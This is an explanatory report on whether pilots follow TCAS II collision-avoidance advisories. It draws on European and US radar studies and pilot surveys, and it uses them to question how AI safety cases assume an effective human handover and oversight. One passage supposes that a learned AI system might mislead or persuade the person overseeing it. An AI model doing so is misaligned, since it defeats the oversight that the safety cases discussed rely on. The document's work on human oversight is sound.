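# Human response to automated advice in safety cases: evidence from aircraft collision avoidance

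## What does a safety case assume when it puts a human in the loop?

Many safety-critical systems detect a danger and recommend an action, which a person then has to carry out. Engineers who argue that such a system is safe often count the danger as dealt with once the system has given the correct advice. They assume that the person will act on it correctly and in time.

Since the 1990s, airliners have carried a system of this kind, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its designers specified, to the half second, how they expect pilots to respond, and ground radars have recorded what pilots did. Researchers can therefore compare the assumed response with the actual one.

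The same assumption appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) illustrates one type of argument with the claim that a system is controllable because "the architecture enforces fail-safe degradation and human handover on fault". A handover helps only if the person who receives control can use it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), that person must be able to see that something is wrong, have time to react, and have a practical way to halt or limit the system. Someone may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards.

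### Where the human response sits in the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At the top stands a claim, for instance that a collision avoidance system makes mid-air collisions acceptably rare in a given airspace. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough for evidence such as test results, simulations or operating records to support it. A formal safety case exists for airliner collision avoidance: EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011) covers operations in European airspace. (EUROCONTROL is the European air traffic organisation, and ACAS II is the international standard that TCAS II equipment meets.)

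Engineers commonly build the argument hazard by hazard. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) sets out a pattern in which they take each cause of a hazard, identify requirements that would remove or reduce it, show that the design implements them, and verify the result. They can verify a valve or a piece of software on a test bench. But if the countermeasure is a person, the requirement might be that the pilot begins to climb within five seconds. Training, procedures and cockpit displays implement that requirement, and only evidence about what pilots do can verify it. An argument that covers only the equipment will lack this evidence but still look complete on paper.

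For collision avoidance, the chain from danger to safety has three steps:

1. The system detects the danger.
2. The system gives correct advice.
3. The crew carries out the advice in time.

All of them have to succeed, so the probability of resolving the danger is a product:

P(resolved) = P(detected) × P(correct advice, given detection) × P(carried out in time, given correct advice)

Suppose, for illustration, that detection and advice each succeed 99% of the time. If crews always respond as advised, the whole chain succeeds about 98% of the time. If they respond as advised only 80% of the time, it succeeds about 78% of the time, and perfect sensors and software would raise that only to 80%.

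Even this calculation is somewhat too favourable, because it counts every failure to follow the advice only as a lost benefit. A crew can also manoeuvre the wrong way. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), inappropriate responses can create greater risks than having no such system.

### How TCAS II works

TCAS II is a last resort for when other measures fail to keep aircraft apart, and it works independently of ground systems. Airspace design and flight planning separate most traffic, and air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet vertically. The US Congress required TCAS II in 1987, after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, extended the requirement worldwide from 2003. At least 25,000 aircraft now carry the system.

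About once a second, TCAS II sends a radio query to nearby aircraft's transponders, the devices that also answer air traffic radar. The delay of the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the altitude. A directional antenna adds a bearing, but it is too imprecise for choosing between a left and a right turn, so the advice is always vertical.

A collision avoidance system cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy collided over Mato Grosso in Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew's knowledge. The failure was in detection, so neither crew received any advice to follow.

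The test for danger uses time instead of distance. In its simplest form, it divides the range between the aircraft by their closing speed. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds left; at 300 knots they have a minute. The software corrects the range to catch aircraft that drift together slowly, and it issues advice only if a separate check on altitude also indicates a conflict.

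The first alert is normally a traffic advisory (TA), 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft are closest. It prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready, and they must not manoeuvre on it. Most traffic advisories lead to nothing further. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory (RA) follows, typically 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. The longer times apply at high altitude, and sudden manoeuvres can cut them short. The advisories differ in what they ask of the pilot:

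| Advisory | Typical spoken alert | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisory | "Traffic, traffic" | Look out and prepare, without manoeuvring |
| Preventive RA | "Monitor vertical speed" | Stay out of a prohibited range of vertical speeds |
| Corrective RA | "Climb, climb" | Change vertical speed, here to a climb of 1,500 feet per minute |
| Strengthening RA | "Increase climb, increase climb" | Steepen the climb to 2,500 feet per minute |
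| Reversal RA | "Descend, descend NOW" | Go the other way |
| Weakening RA | "Level off, level off" | Level off, once there is enough vertical distance |

To choose a resolution advisory, the software first projects the paths its own aircraft would take in a climb and in a descent, assuming the other aircraft continues in a straight line. It normally selects the direction that leaves more vertical distance at closest approach, with a preference for not crossing the other aircraft's altitude. Then it selects the mildest instruction in that direction that still provides a required distance. In an example from *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the required distance is 400 feet and the better direction is down. The software compares four instructions: limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, do not climb, descend at 1,500, and descend at 2,500. It tells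 the pilot to descend at 1,500 because that is the mildest instruction that achieves 400 feet. The software repeats its assessment every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advice.

When both aircraft carry the system, the two units must not send both crews in the same direction. A unit that has chosen a direction transmits a restriction to the other, such as "do not pass above". Usually one unit identifies the threat slightly earlier and chooses the direction that suits the geometry, and the other then takes the opposite. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment. The aircraft whose transponder has the lower address number then keeps its advisory, and the other aircraft's advisory reverses. EUROCONTROL reports that only one aircraft of the pair receives a resolution advisory in 80% of cases and both do in 16%, so most encounters do not raise this problem.

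Coordination ensures that the two advisories are compatible. Compatible flight paths still depend on two crews who cannot consult each other.

### The duty to follow an advisory

The rules leave pilots little discretion. ICAO's procedures require them to respond to a resolution advisory immediately, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and to follow it even when a controller has instructed otherwise. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby terrain take precedence over it. Pilots must respond even if they can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one, or at one that is about to respond to its own advisory. The pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, but on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly it while the crew monitors.

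The pilot is still responsible for avoiding a collision. In a letter on collision avoidance, ICAO (2022) repeated the rule that nothing relieves the pilot-in-command of the duty to take whatever action "will best avert a collision". The FAA, the US regulator, states in an advisory circular that the system does not alter or diminish the crew's responsibility or authority.

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains that TCAS II has no information about hazardous weather, terrain, aircraft without transponders or the controller's instructions. Pilots may know about all of these, so the system only advises them. A safety case for TCAS II therefore relies on pilots being instructed to follow its advice in nearly all cases, even though they keep the authority to refuse.

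### The standard pilot model

A response model states what a person does after receiving advice: whether they act, when, how strongly and in which direction. The international standard for collision avoidance contains one, the standard pilot model. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a simulation study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, gives its values:

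- After a first resolution advisory, the pilot begins to respond after 5 seconds and accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.
- After a later, modified advisory, the delay is 2.5 seconds. The acceleration is again 0.25 g, or 0.35 g if the new advisory reverses or strengthens the earlier one.

The model's acceleration applies only when the advisory calls for a change of vertical speed. EUROCONTROL asks pilots for almost the same acceleration, a quarter of a g after a first advisory and a third of a g after a reversal or a strengthening. The modelled response does not vary, so the pilot is never distracted, never responds weakly and never goes the wrong way. To allow for pilots who do not act, analysts have to add a response probability, which is the share of advisories that pilots follow.

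*Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025), from the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, describes this standard response as "implicit in the collision avoidance algorithms". TCAS II uses the 5-second delay and the 0.25 g acceleration in its projections, both when it compares a climb with a descent and when it determines how strong the instruction should be. It therefore bases its advice on the modelled pilot's response, regardless of who is flying.

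A rough calculation shows how much depends on those numbers. Suppose an aircraft is in level flight between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, with a threat at the same altitude, and the pilot receives a "climb" advisory 25 seconds before closest approach. The modeled pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and about 3 more to reach 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), gaining some 40 feet. The remaining 17 seconds add about 420 feet, for a total of roughly 460. The TCAS II target at this altitude is 350 feet. A pilot who starts 5 seconds later than the model assumes gains only about 335 feet and misses the target. The software may well detect the shortfall and call for a steeper climb, but that advisory also assumes a prompt response, this time within 2.5 seconds.

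The timing of the advice also depends on the model. The warning has to come early enough to allow for the pilot's delay, but each extra second of warning adds alerts for encounters that would have resolved themselves. When the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research, studied automatic responses to advisories, it also investigated a shorter warning time, which a quicker response might allow. The rules for reversing an advisory also take the pilot's response time into account. One type of reversal in the current version is for aircraft that keep converging because one crew is not complying. It requires at least 10 seconds to have passed since the first advisory, so that the pilot has had time to comply, and at least 4 seconds to remain before closest approach, because a pilot could hardly respond correctly in less.

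### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

Actual collisions are too rare to serve as a measure of performance. Analysts count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead, events in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. This definition lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten such events would be a real collision. The usual measure of safety benefit is the risk ratio:

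risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) ÷ P(NMAC without the system)

A ratio of 0 would mean that the system prevents every near mid-air collision, a ratio of 1 that it makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 that it increases the risk. Katz and colleagues report that, in earlier simulations, TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it and about 62 when both did. These reductions correspond to ratios of roughly 0.13 and 0.016. The second figure holds only if both crews respond to their advisories.

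*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* reports that the simulations that produce such estimates mostly use the standard pilot model again. If designers choose the advice using a pilot model and analysts then test it with the same model, the test can expose faults in the software, but only records from actual flights can show whether real pilots behave differently.

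### Why this case is informative

TCAS II transmits a report to the ground whenever it issues a resolution advisory, and radar tracks the aircraft afterwards, so investigators can compare the recorded vertical speed with the advised one. One US data set, from the areas around 20 large airports between 2008 and 2016, contains 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Many of the responses in such records differ from the standard model of how pilots respond.

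Individual pilots rarely receive an advisory. In core European airspace, one occurs about every 7,259 flight hours, and in a worldwide survey of 3,800 pilots, 36.5% said they had experienced at least one in the previous five years. The evidence therefore concerns pilots responding to an alarm they have trained for but seldom encounter.

In other respects the conditions favour compliance. The advice is specific, down to the vertical speed, and the rule is to follow it, so a pilot does not have to work out what a warning means or whether acting on it is allowed. When pilots still respond late or not at all, unclear advice or duties are less likely to be the whole explanation than in most settings where people supervise a machine.

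TCAS II uses hand-written if-then rules, not machine learning, and the same inputs always produce the same advice. Its successor family, ACAS X, takes its advice from tables computed by optimisation, though most of the operational record comes from the rule-based system. That record can support conclusions about how people respond to automated advice in general, but it contains no evidence about the particular ways a learned model might mislead or persuade the person overseeing it.

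## How often, and how fast, do pilots follow collision avoidance advisories?

In the most detailed European study, pilots had correctly followed a first resolution advisory within eight seconds in 38% of cases by one definition and 55% by another. For advisories to climb or descend, the share was about a third at best under both definitions. Separate recordings from on board aircraft indicate that pilots start to respond after about 5 seconds on average, as in the standard pilot model, but that their responses vary and are mostly gentler than in the model.

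### The European radar study

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), written for EUROCONTROL, analysed 12 months of radar recordings from core European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The recordings contained 1,084 encounters in which at least one aircraft received a resolution advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski excluded advisories shorter than 8 seconds, which may end before a pilot can change the aircraft's vertical speed, leaving 1,176 first advisories.

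About 65% of these (759) were instructions to level off. TCAS II typically issues them when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned altitude while another aircraft occupies the next level, 1,000 feet away. The system's projection does not account for the pilot's intention to level off, so it predicts a collision. Only 148 advisories were to climb, 122 were to descend, and three were to maintain the current vertical speed. The remaining 144 were preventive, and the researchers could not score them because the transponder's message omits the vertical speed limit. They scored the other 1,032.

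Radar measures pilots' responses imprecisely. The tracking software updates every 4 seconds and the advisory messages have no time stamp, so a pilot may have had a few seconds more than the nominal eight to respond. But the tracker lags behind a real change in vertical speed, which makes a prompt response look late.

### Method A: the vertical speed after 8 seconds

The first scoring method follows IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance that the airlines' trade association wrote with EUROCONTROL. It considers only the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment after the advisory. A climb advisory asks for 1,500 to 2,000 feet per minute, and the scores are:

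- **Followed:** climbing at 1,201 to 2,200 feet per minute.
- **Not followed, or too weak:** anything from level flight to a climb of 1,200.
- **Opposite:** descending.
- **Excessive:** climbing faster than 2,200.

When an advisory tells a climbing aircraft to level off, the pilot counts as having followed it once the climb rate falls to 300 feet per minute. If the aircraft is still climbing at more than 500 feet per minute, the response counts as "opposite".

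Under Method A, pilots were following the advisory at 8 seconds in 38% of cases. Their response was too weak in 24%, opposite in 34% and excessive in 4%. These were the first results to appear. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) presented them to a wider aviation audience, and the international federations of pilots and controllers passed them on to their members. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* reports that in 34% of cases pilots "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction".

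Method A cannot support that reading. An aircraft can score "opposite" because it was already going the wrong way when the advisory came and its pilot has not finished correcting it. A pilot who obeys the standard model exactly does nothing for 5 seconds and then changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second, which is 0.25 g. After 8 seconds the total change is about 1,448 feet per minute. Whether that is enough for Method A depends on the starting point:

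| Vertical speed at the advisory (feet per minute) | Advisory | Vertical speed after 8 seconds, standard pilot | Method A score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Climb | 1,448 up | Followed |
| 1,000 down | Climb | 448 up | Too weak |
| 2,000 down | Climb | 552 down | Opposite |
| 2,100 up | Level off | 652 up | Opposite |

Michalski and Drozdowski point out that a pilot in level flight needs 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, slightly longer than the test allows. Method A's margin of 300 feet per minute covers that case, but it is too small for an aircraft that starts in the wrong direction. Aircraft that receive level-off advisories are nearly always in that position, because these advisories are meant to stop a climb or a descent. They found that the "opposite" responses to level-off advisories began at an average vertical speed above 2,100 feet per minute, and a model pilot starting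 at that speed would also fail the test.

### Method B: the change the pilot could have achieved

After the first edition appeared, experts questioned whether pilots could meet these thresholds in the time allowed, and the researchers added a second method. Method B starts from the aircraft's vertical speed at the moment of the advisory, adds the change that the standard pilot would achieve, and subtracts 300 feet per minute for noise in the radar data. For a climb advisory at 8 seconds, in feet per minute:

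achievable speed = starting speed + (3 × 483) − 300

target = the smaller of the achievable speed and 1,200

A pilot has followed the advisory if the aircraft exceeds the target vertical speed without climbing faster than 2,200 ft/min. The response is weak if the vertical speed changes by more than 300 ft/min in the right direction but does not reach the target. A change of up to 300 ft/min in either direction counts as no response, and a change of more than 300 ft/min in the wrong direction counts as an opposite response.

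By this method, pilots followed 55% of advisories at 8 seconds, responded weakly to 31%, did not respond to 9%, went the opposite way in 1% and overdid the manoeuvre in 4%.

The scoring rule accounts for the gap between these percentages and Method A's, although these cover only 894 advisories and Method A's cover 1,032. The study's tables show that the smaller sample leaves out the three instructions to maintain vertical speed and 135 level-off advisories that lasted less than 16 seconds. A separate breakdown by starting vertical speed includes the short level-offs, and adding up its 1,029 cases gives the same rounded percentages (55, 31, 9, 1 and 4).

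| First advisory | Cases | Followed (A) | Opposite (A) | Followed (B) | Weak (B) | No response (B) | Opposite (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | 28% | 4% | 0.1% |

Level-off advisories account for 315 of Method A's 348 "opposite" responses. Drozdowski and Michalski explained in 2020 that in these cases "the vertical rate was increased rather than reduced". Under Method B, that happened in one of 759 level-off advisories. Most of the other pilots were levelling off, some of them late. Method A also shows this when it assesses responses later. For level-offs that stop a climb, the share it classes as opposite falls from 42% at 8 seconds to 22% at 12 seconds and 14% at 16 seconds, although each later figure covers only the advisories that lasted that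 long.

The researchers suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses, but they leave open which method is better until both can be checked against data recorded on board. IATA's guidance allows airlines to use either. Method B is more suitable for testing the standard pilot model because it checks whether the pilot did roughly what the model assumes. However, it is lenient in some cases. A pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute who is told to level off passes at 8 seconds while still climbing at 950 feet per minute. An aircraft already climbing at 1,300 feet per minute when it receives a climb advisory passes even if the pilot does nothing.

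### Climb and descend advisories

The two methods give much closer results for advisories to climb or descend. By either method, pilots followed 46 (26%) of the 179 such advisories still active at 12 seconds. Across both methods and all the times assessed, the share ranges from 14% to 34%.

Climb and descend advisories deserve more weight than their number suggests, because they more often mean that the aircraft will pass too close unless one changes its flight path. Many level-off advisories concern aircraft that would have leveled off 1,000 feet apart anyway. These less dangerous cases dominate the overall figure of 55%, so a safety case that used it as the response probability in a serious encounter would probably be too optimistic.

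Unfinished corrections do not explain the low figure either. An aircraft in level flight has no vertical speed in the wrong direction to cancel, so the two methods set almost the same target, about 1,150 to 1,200 feet per minute. Of the 38 climb or descend advisories to aircraft in level flight, pilots followed two, responded weakly to 11, did not respond measurably to 24, and went the wrong way on one. The sample is small, but this is the simplest manoeuvre in the data set and it has the worst results.

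Many pilots evidently climbed more gently than the advisories required, so late responses alone do not explain the low rate of compliance. At 12 seconds, pilots were following only 21% of the climb advisories still in force and responding weakly to 42%. Under Method B, a pilot in level flight who began to climb as late as 9.5 seconds after the advisory would still count as following it at 12 seconds, provided the manoeuvre was as strong as the model's.

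Michalski and Drozdowski also used Method B to see how responses changed between 8 and 12 seconds. Depending on the type of advisory, 67% to 78% of pilots stayed in the same response category. Of 177 pilots with a weak response to a level-off advisory at 8 seconds, 78 were following it at 12 seconds. For climb and descend advisories, only 6 of 66 improved this way. Another 41 pilots had not responded at 8 seconds to a climb or descend advisory that was still active at 12 seconds. By then, none of them was following it, one had begun a weak response and four had moved the wrong way. A response model that treats these pilots as merely slow would therefore be wrong, at least over the seconds that matter most.

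### Differences between groups of pilots

Overall, airline crews followed 59% of advisories at 8 seconds under Method B, compared with 51% for cargo operators, 41% for military and other flights, and 40% for business aircraft. The cargo group had only 35 advisories, and the military and other group only 46. For climb and descend advisories, airline crews did only slightly better than average, following 64 of 186 (34%), compared with 31% for all pilots.

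Airbus and Boeing crews showed no clear difference. Embraer regional jet crews had the highest rate among the aircraft types, 72% of 117 advisories, but the researchers caution that many of these groups are small and the data are noisy.

In the same study, pilots followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet according to Method A, the lowest share in any altitude band. This contradicts a common belief that pilots disregard advisories mainly at low altitude, where they can more easily see the other aircraft.

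### When the advice changes

In 169 cases a second advisory replaced the first. Pilots appear to have handled these better. By Method A at 8 seconds, they followed 48% of second advisories, compared with 38% of first advisories. But more than four in five of the second advisories were weakening advisories, which only require the pilot to level off. The usual fault with these was to level off too slowly, which disturbs other traffic but seldom brings the two aircraft closer.

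The other 29 second advisories required a new or stronger manoeuvre, including three to descend after an earlier climb and two to climb after an earlier descent. Pilots flew 18 of the 29 too weakly or in the wrong direction. The study rightly treats this as a concern, since such an advisory means that the first one is not working. However, 29 advisories are too few for a reliable rate, and Method A's problem with starting speeds is worst in a reversal.

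### What happened to the vertical distance

To see whether poor responses mattered, the researchers compared vertical distances at closest approach in encounters where the aircraft had received a single advisory and passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. As expected, the average distance after climb and descend advisories was larger when pilots followed them. Under Method B, the average after a descend advisory was 393 feet when the pilot followed it, 336 feet after a weak response and 250 feet after none. For climb advisories, it was 625 feet when pilots followed them and 297 feet when they did not respond. In one case without a response, the vertical distance was 24 feet.

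The comparison covers only 38 advisories, seven of which pilots followed. The sample also favours bad outcomes, because a good response may have taken an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from the other and so out of the sample. The figures suggest that following the advice helps, but do not show how much. The comparison is not valid for level-off advisories, because the closest approach may come long after the pilot's response. In one example, the pilot complied more than 20 seconds late and the aircraft still passed 952 feet apart.

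Compliance rates also leave out flights on which pilots could not have received a resolution advisory. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 1.4% flew for more than 5 minutes without a working TCAS II. A further 0.6% spent at least 5 minutes above 10,000 feet in a mode that gives only traffic advisories, probably in most cases because the crew had selected the wrong setting. A safety case has to count these flights separately, because training pilots to follow advisories better would not fix either problem.

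### How quickly pilots respond

Equipment on board an aircraft can measure a response delay of 5 seconds, which radar can hardly do because it updates only every few seconds. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* summarises an analysis of 79 resolution advisories recorded on board the aircraft of four European airlines between 2002 and 2004. The average delay after a first advisory was close to the standard model's 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. After a modified advisory, pilots took a little longer than the model's 2.5 seconds. Their accelerations were mostly below the model's values, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 g.

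The standard model describes the average pilot's delay fairly well. But if delays follow a normal distribution, about half of pilots start later than the model assumes, and one in six takes more than 6.5 seconds. The average delay also includes only pilots who responded, so it doesn't show how many never do.

The spread may explain some of the weak responses in the radar study. For an aircraft in level flight, Method B's tolerance at 8 seconds allows for only about 0.6 seconds of extra delay. A pilot who starts at 6.5 seconds and accelerates at 0.21 g falls one standard deviation short of the model on each measure. At 8 seconds, the aircraft is climbing at about 600 feet per minute, roughly half of what Method B requires. This response is well within the normal range but would be scored "weak" unless the radar's late timing happened to give the pilot a few extra seconds. Weak responses at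 8 seconds therefore include some that are only a little slow, but this is less likely to explain weak responses at 12 seconds.

The recordings are more than 20 years old and come from only four airlines. Airlines collect far more data of this kind and regularly review how their crews respond, but Drozdowski and Michalski report that airlines typically do not share the results.

### The Boston study

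An older American study, by Kuchar and Drumm, used a stricter standard. A radar near Boston recorded 1,725 advisory events in about 200,000 flight hours between June 2005 and January 2006. The system assumes that a pilot given a climb advisory will respond within 5 seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. Pilots did both in only 13% of cases. In 63% they manoeuvred in the right direction but more slowly or less strongly than assumed, and in 24% they manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

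The 13% figure partly reflects how the researchers measured delay. They counted the time from the advisory until the vertical speed had changed by at least 400 feet per minute, a change that takes about 0.8 seconds at 0.25 g. A pilot who started to climb exactly 5 seconds after the advisory would have a measured delay of about 5.8 seconds and would fail if the 5-second limit were strictly applied. The radar also reported positions only every 5 seconds, which is coarse for checking a 5-second limit.

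Advisories were also much more frequent around Boston, where aircraft received one about every 116 flight hours, compared with one in more than 7,000 in core European airspace. Kuchar and Drumm attribute the high rate partly to the American practice of letting pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by sight in good weather. Pilots doing so may consider an advisory unnecessary. The Boston results confirm that pilots' responses to climb advisories often fall short of the model, but the difference between Boston's 13% and Europe's 30% should not be taken as evidence that pilots improved.

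### One response, several compliance rates

The main choice in a risk calculation is whether to count a weak response as a response. In the European data under Method B, pilots' responses matched the model for 31% of climb and descend advisories. If weak and excessive manoeuvres in the right direction also count, the figure is 73%. For all types of first advisory together, the same change raises the figure from 55% to 90%. Either figure could appear in a safety case as "the response probability", but the higher one is safe to use only if the calculation also represents how weak many of those responses are. A calculation that gives every responding pilot the standard response includes manoeuvres that many of them did not fly.

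Differences like this make published rates hard to compare. In a large American data set, the response rate was 62% outside parallel approaches, while an estimate based on a survey of pilots is that about 11% of advisories are not followed. The survey estimate is close to the 10% of European cases that Method B classifies as no response or an opposite response, so pilots may not count a weak response as non-compliance.

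Compliance rates also depend on the period over which they are measured. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. An average over time hides short lapses, and in a half-minute encounter a short lapse can come at the most dangerous moment.

Since 2022, the industry has moved towards Method B. SKYbrary has offered an online tool for scoring responses since 2025, and IATA planned that year to add indicators based on Method B to the system in which airlines pool their flight data. The radar recordings behind the European rates date from before October 2020. If airlines publish their Method B results, those results could settle much of what radar leaves uncertain. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025)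 notes that reports of advisories in Switzerland have been more frequent since 2022, but counts of advisories don't measure how pilots responded.

| Study | Advisories | What counts as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, on airborne recordings from 2002–2004 | 79, four European airlines | No pass mark; delay and acceleration measured directly | Mean delay about 5 seconds after a first advisory, standard deviation about 1.5; acceleration mostly below the model |
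| Kuchar and Drumm, radar, 2005–2006 | Climb advisories near Boston | Response within 5 seconds, reaching 1,500 feet per minute | 13% full, 63% slower or weaker, 24% opposite |
| Pritchett and Fleming | Experimental runs | Share of the advisory's duration, or compliance throughout | 96.6% of the duration; 68% of runs |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method A at 8 seconds | 1,032 in Europe | Vertical speed within a fixed band | 38% followed, 24% too weak, 34% opposite, 4% excessive |
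| The same, at 12 seconds | 875 | As above | 55% followed, 17% too weak, 17% opposite, 11% excessive |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method B at 8 seconds | 894 in Europe | Change in vertical speed that the standard pilot model would achieve, less a tolerance | 55% followed, 31% weak, 9% no response, 1% opposite, 4% excessive |
| The same, at 12 seconds | 803 | As above | 54% followed, 28% weak, 6% no response, 1% opposite, 11% excessive |

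## Why do pilots delay, weaken or refuse an advisory?

The most common reason pilots give for not following an advisory is that they could see the other aircraft. Experiments suggest that pilots also check the advice against their own picture of the traffic, and the two often differ. Both reasons help to explain why pilots refuse an advisory, but they explain less well why so many pilots manoeuvre in the right direction too gently.

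### What pilots say

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reports on an anonymous online survey of 3,800 pilots. Of the 1,321 who had experienced an advisory in the previous five years and answered the follow-up questions, 194 (15%) recalled at least one that they could not follow or did not follow precisely. The reasons come from a smaller group of 131 pilots:

| Reason | Pilots | Share |
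|---|---|---|
| Had the other aircraft in sight, or avoided it by eye | 59 | 45% |
| Advisory ended before they could respond | 20 | 15% |
| Nearness to the ground | 14 | 11% |
| Did not trust the system | 6 | 5% |
| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 6 | 5% |
| Contrary instruction from a controller | 5 | 4% |
| Other reasons | 21 | 16% |

In about three-quarters of these answers, pilots described a decision. Two pilots had not noticed the advisory, and only four blamed a late response or a wrong control input. When asked what they did instead, 46% said they had not manoeuvred, 35% said they had flown a lower vertical speed than the advisory required, 13% a higher one, and 6% said they had manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

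EUROCONTROL says about 38% of the reasons might be legitimate. International rules excuse pilots when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft because of nearness to the ground, other cockpit warnings or the limits of the aircraft's performance (14%). The study adds cases where the advisory was too short, came on a parallel approach or seemed false to the pilot (24%). It counts the six pilots who did not trust the system as the cases of false advisories, which is generous because a pilot can distrust a correct advisory. Having the traffic in sight does not count as a valid reason, and it accounts for 73% of the remaining answers.

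The survey was voluntary and asked pilots to remember events up to five years old, many of them breaches of the rules. It also covers only the failures that pilots noticed. In the survey, climb advisories made up 34% of the advisories that pilots followed and 34% of those they did not, so the type of advisory seemed to make no difference. In the radar data, however, pilots flew climbs and descents much less accurately than level-offs. Many pilots whose responses were scored as too weak in the radar study probably believed they had complied.

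### Sight explains less at high altitude

Each pilot in the survey described one advisory, which makes it possible to compare altitudes:

| Altitude | Followed | Not followed | Traffic in sight | Too short | Near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3,000 feet | 124 | 64 | 32 | 7 | 12 |
| 3,000 to 20,000 feet | 453 | 48 | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| Above 20,000 feet | 342 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The last three columns give the main reasons for not following. Below 3,000 feet, pilots did not follow about a third of the advisories they described, half of those times because they had the traffic in sight. Above 20,000 feet, they did not follow 7%, and fewer than a quarter of those refusals were for that reason. These percentages are not true compliance rates, because the survey directed pilots who had failed to follow an advisory to describe that one. They still clearly show that pilots refuse advisories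 because they have the traffic in sight mostly at low altitude.

One likely reason is distance, because a pilot has a much better chance of seeing a nearby aircraft and judging its path. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS II can issue a resolution advisory 35 seconds before closest approach, when two jets closing at 900 knots are almost 9 nautical miles apart. At 3,000 feet the threshold is 20 seconds, when two aircraft closing at 300 knots are less than 2 miles apart.

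Using radar data, Drozdowski and Michalski found that 67% of the first advisories requiring a change of vertical speed came above 18,000 feet, so low-altitude flying cannot account for most of Europe's poor compliance. Their study did not look into pilots' reasons, according to SKYbrary's summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

Some pilots may respond weakly because the required manoeuvre is very small at cruising speed. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, a briefing for the FAA (Gallo and Tillotson, 2012), says a climb or descend advisory requires a pitch change of about 2 degrees en route, compared with 5 to 7 degrees on approach. At 450 knots, each degree adds about 800 feet per minute, so a pilot who raises the nose by one degree instead of two climbs at roughly half the advised rate. The instruments show the error, but the pilot has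 to notice and correct it within seconds. This would produce weak responses without any decision to disobey, though nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

### Why pilots check the advice

TCAS II's designers assumed that pilots would carry out an advisory without first working out whether it was right. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, argue that many pilots treat it as one more piece of information to weigh. They give three reasons why a pilot might want to confirm an alert:

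- The system might fail, and because it deals with rare events, pilots seldom see it work well enough to build up confidence.
- The system might lack information that the pilot has, such as what the other crew has just said on the radio.
- The pilot might simply trust their own judgement more.

Checking an advisory takes time, so it can delay a pilot's response even when the pilot ends up agreeing. It also makes compliance a poor measure of trust, because a pilot who follows an advisory may have accepted it at once or may have assessed the situation and reached the same conclusion.

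Pritchett and Hansman then tested whether people agree more with an alert when their display shows the reason for it. The task was a parallel approach, in which two aircraft descend side by side to neighbouring runways. Participants watched a traffic display and indicated when the other aircraft was straying towards them. They could ignore the automatic alerts.

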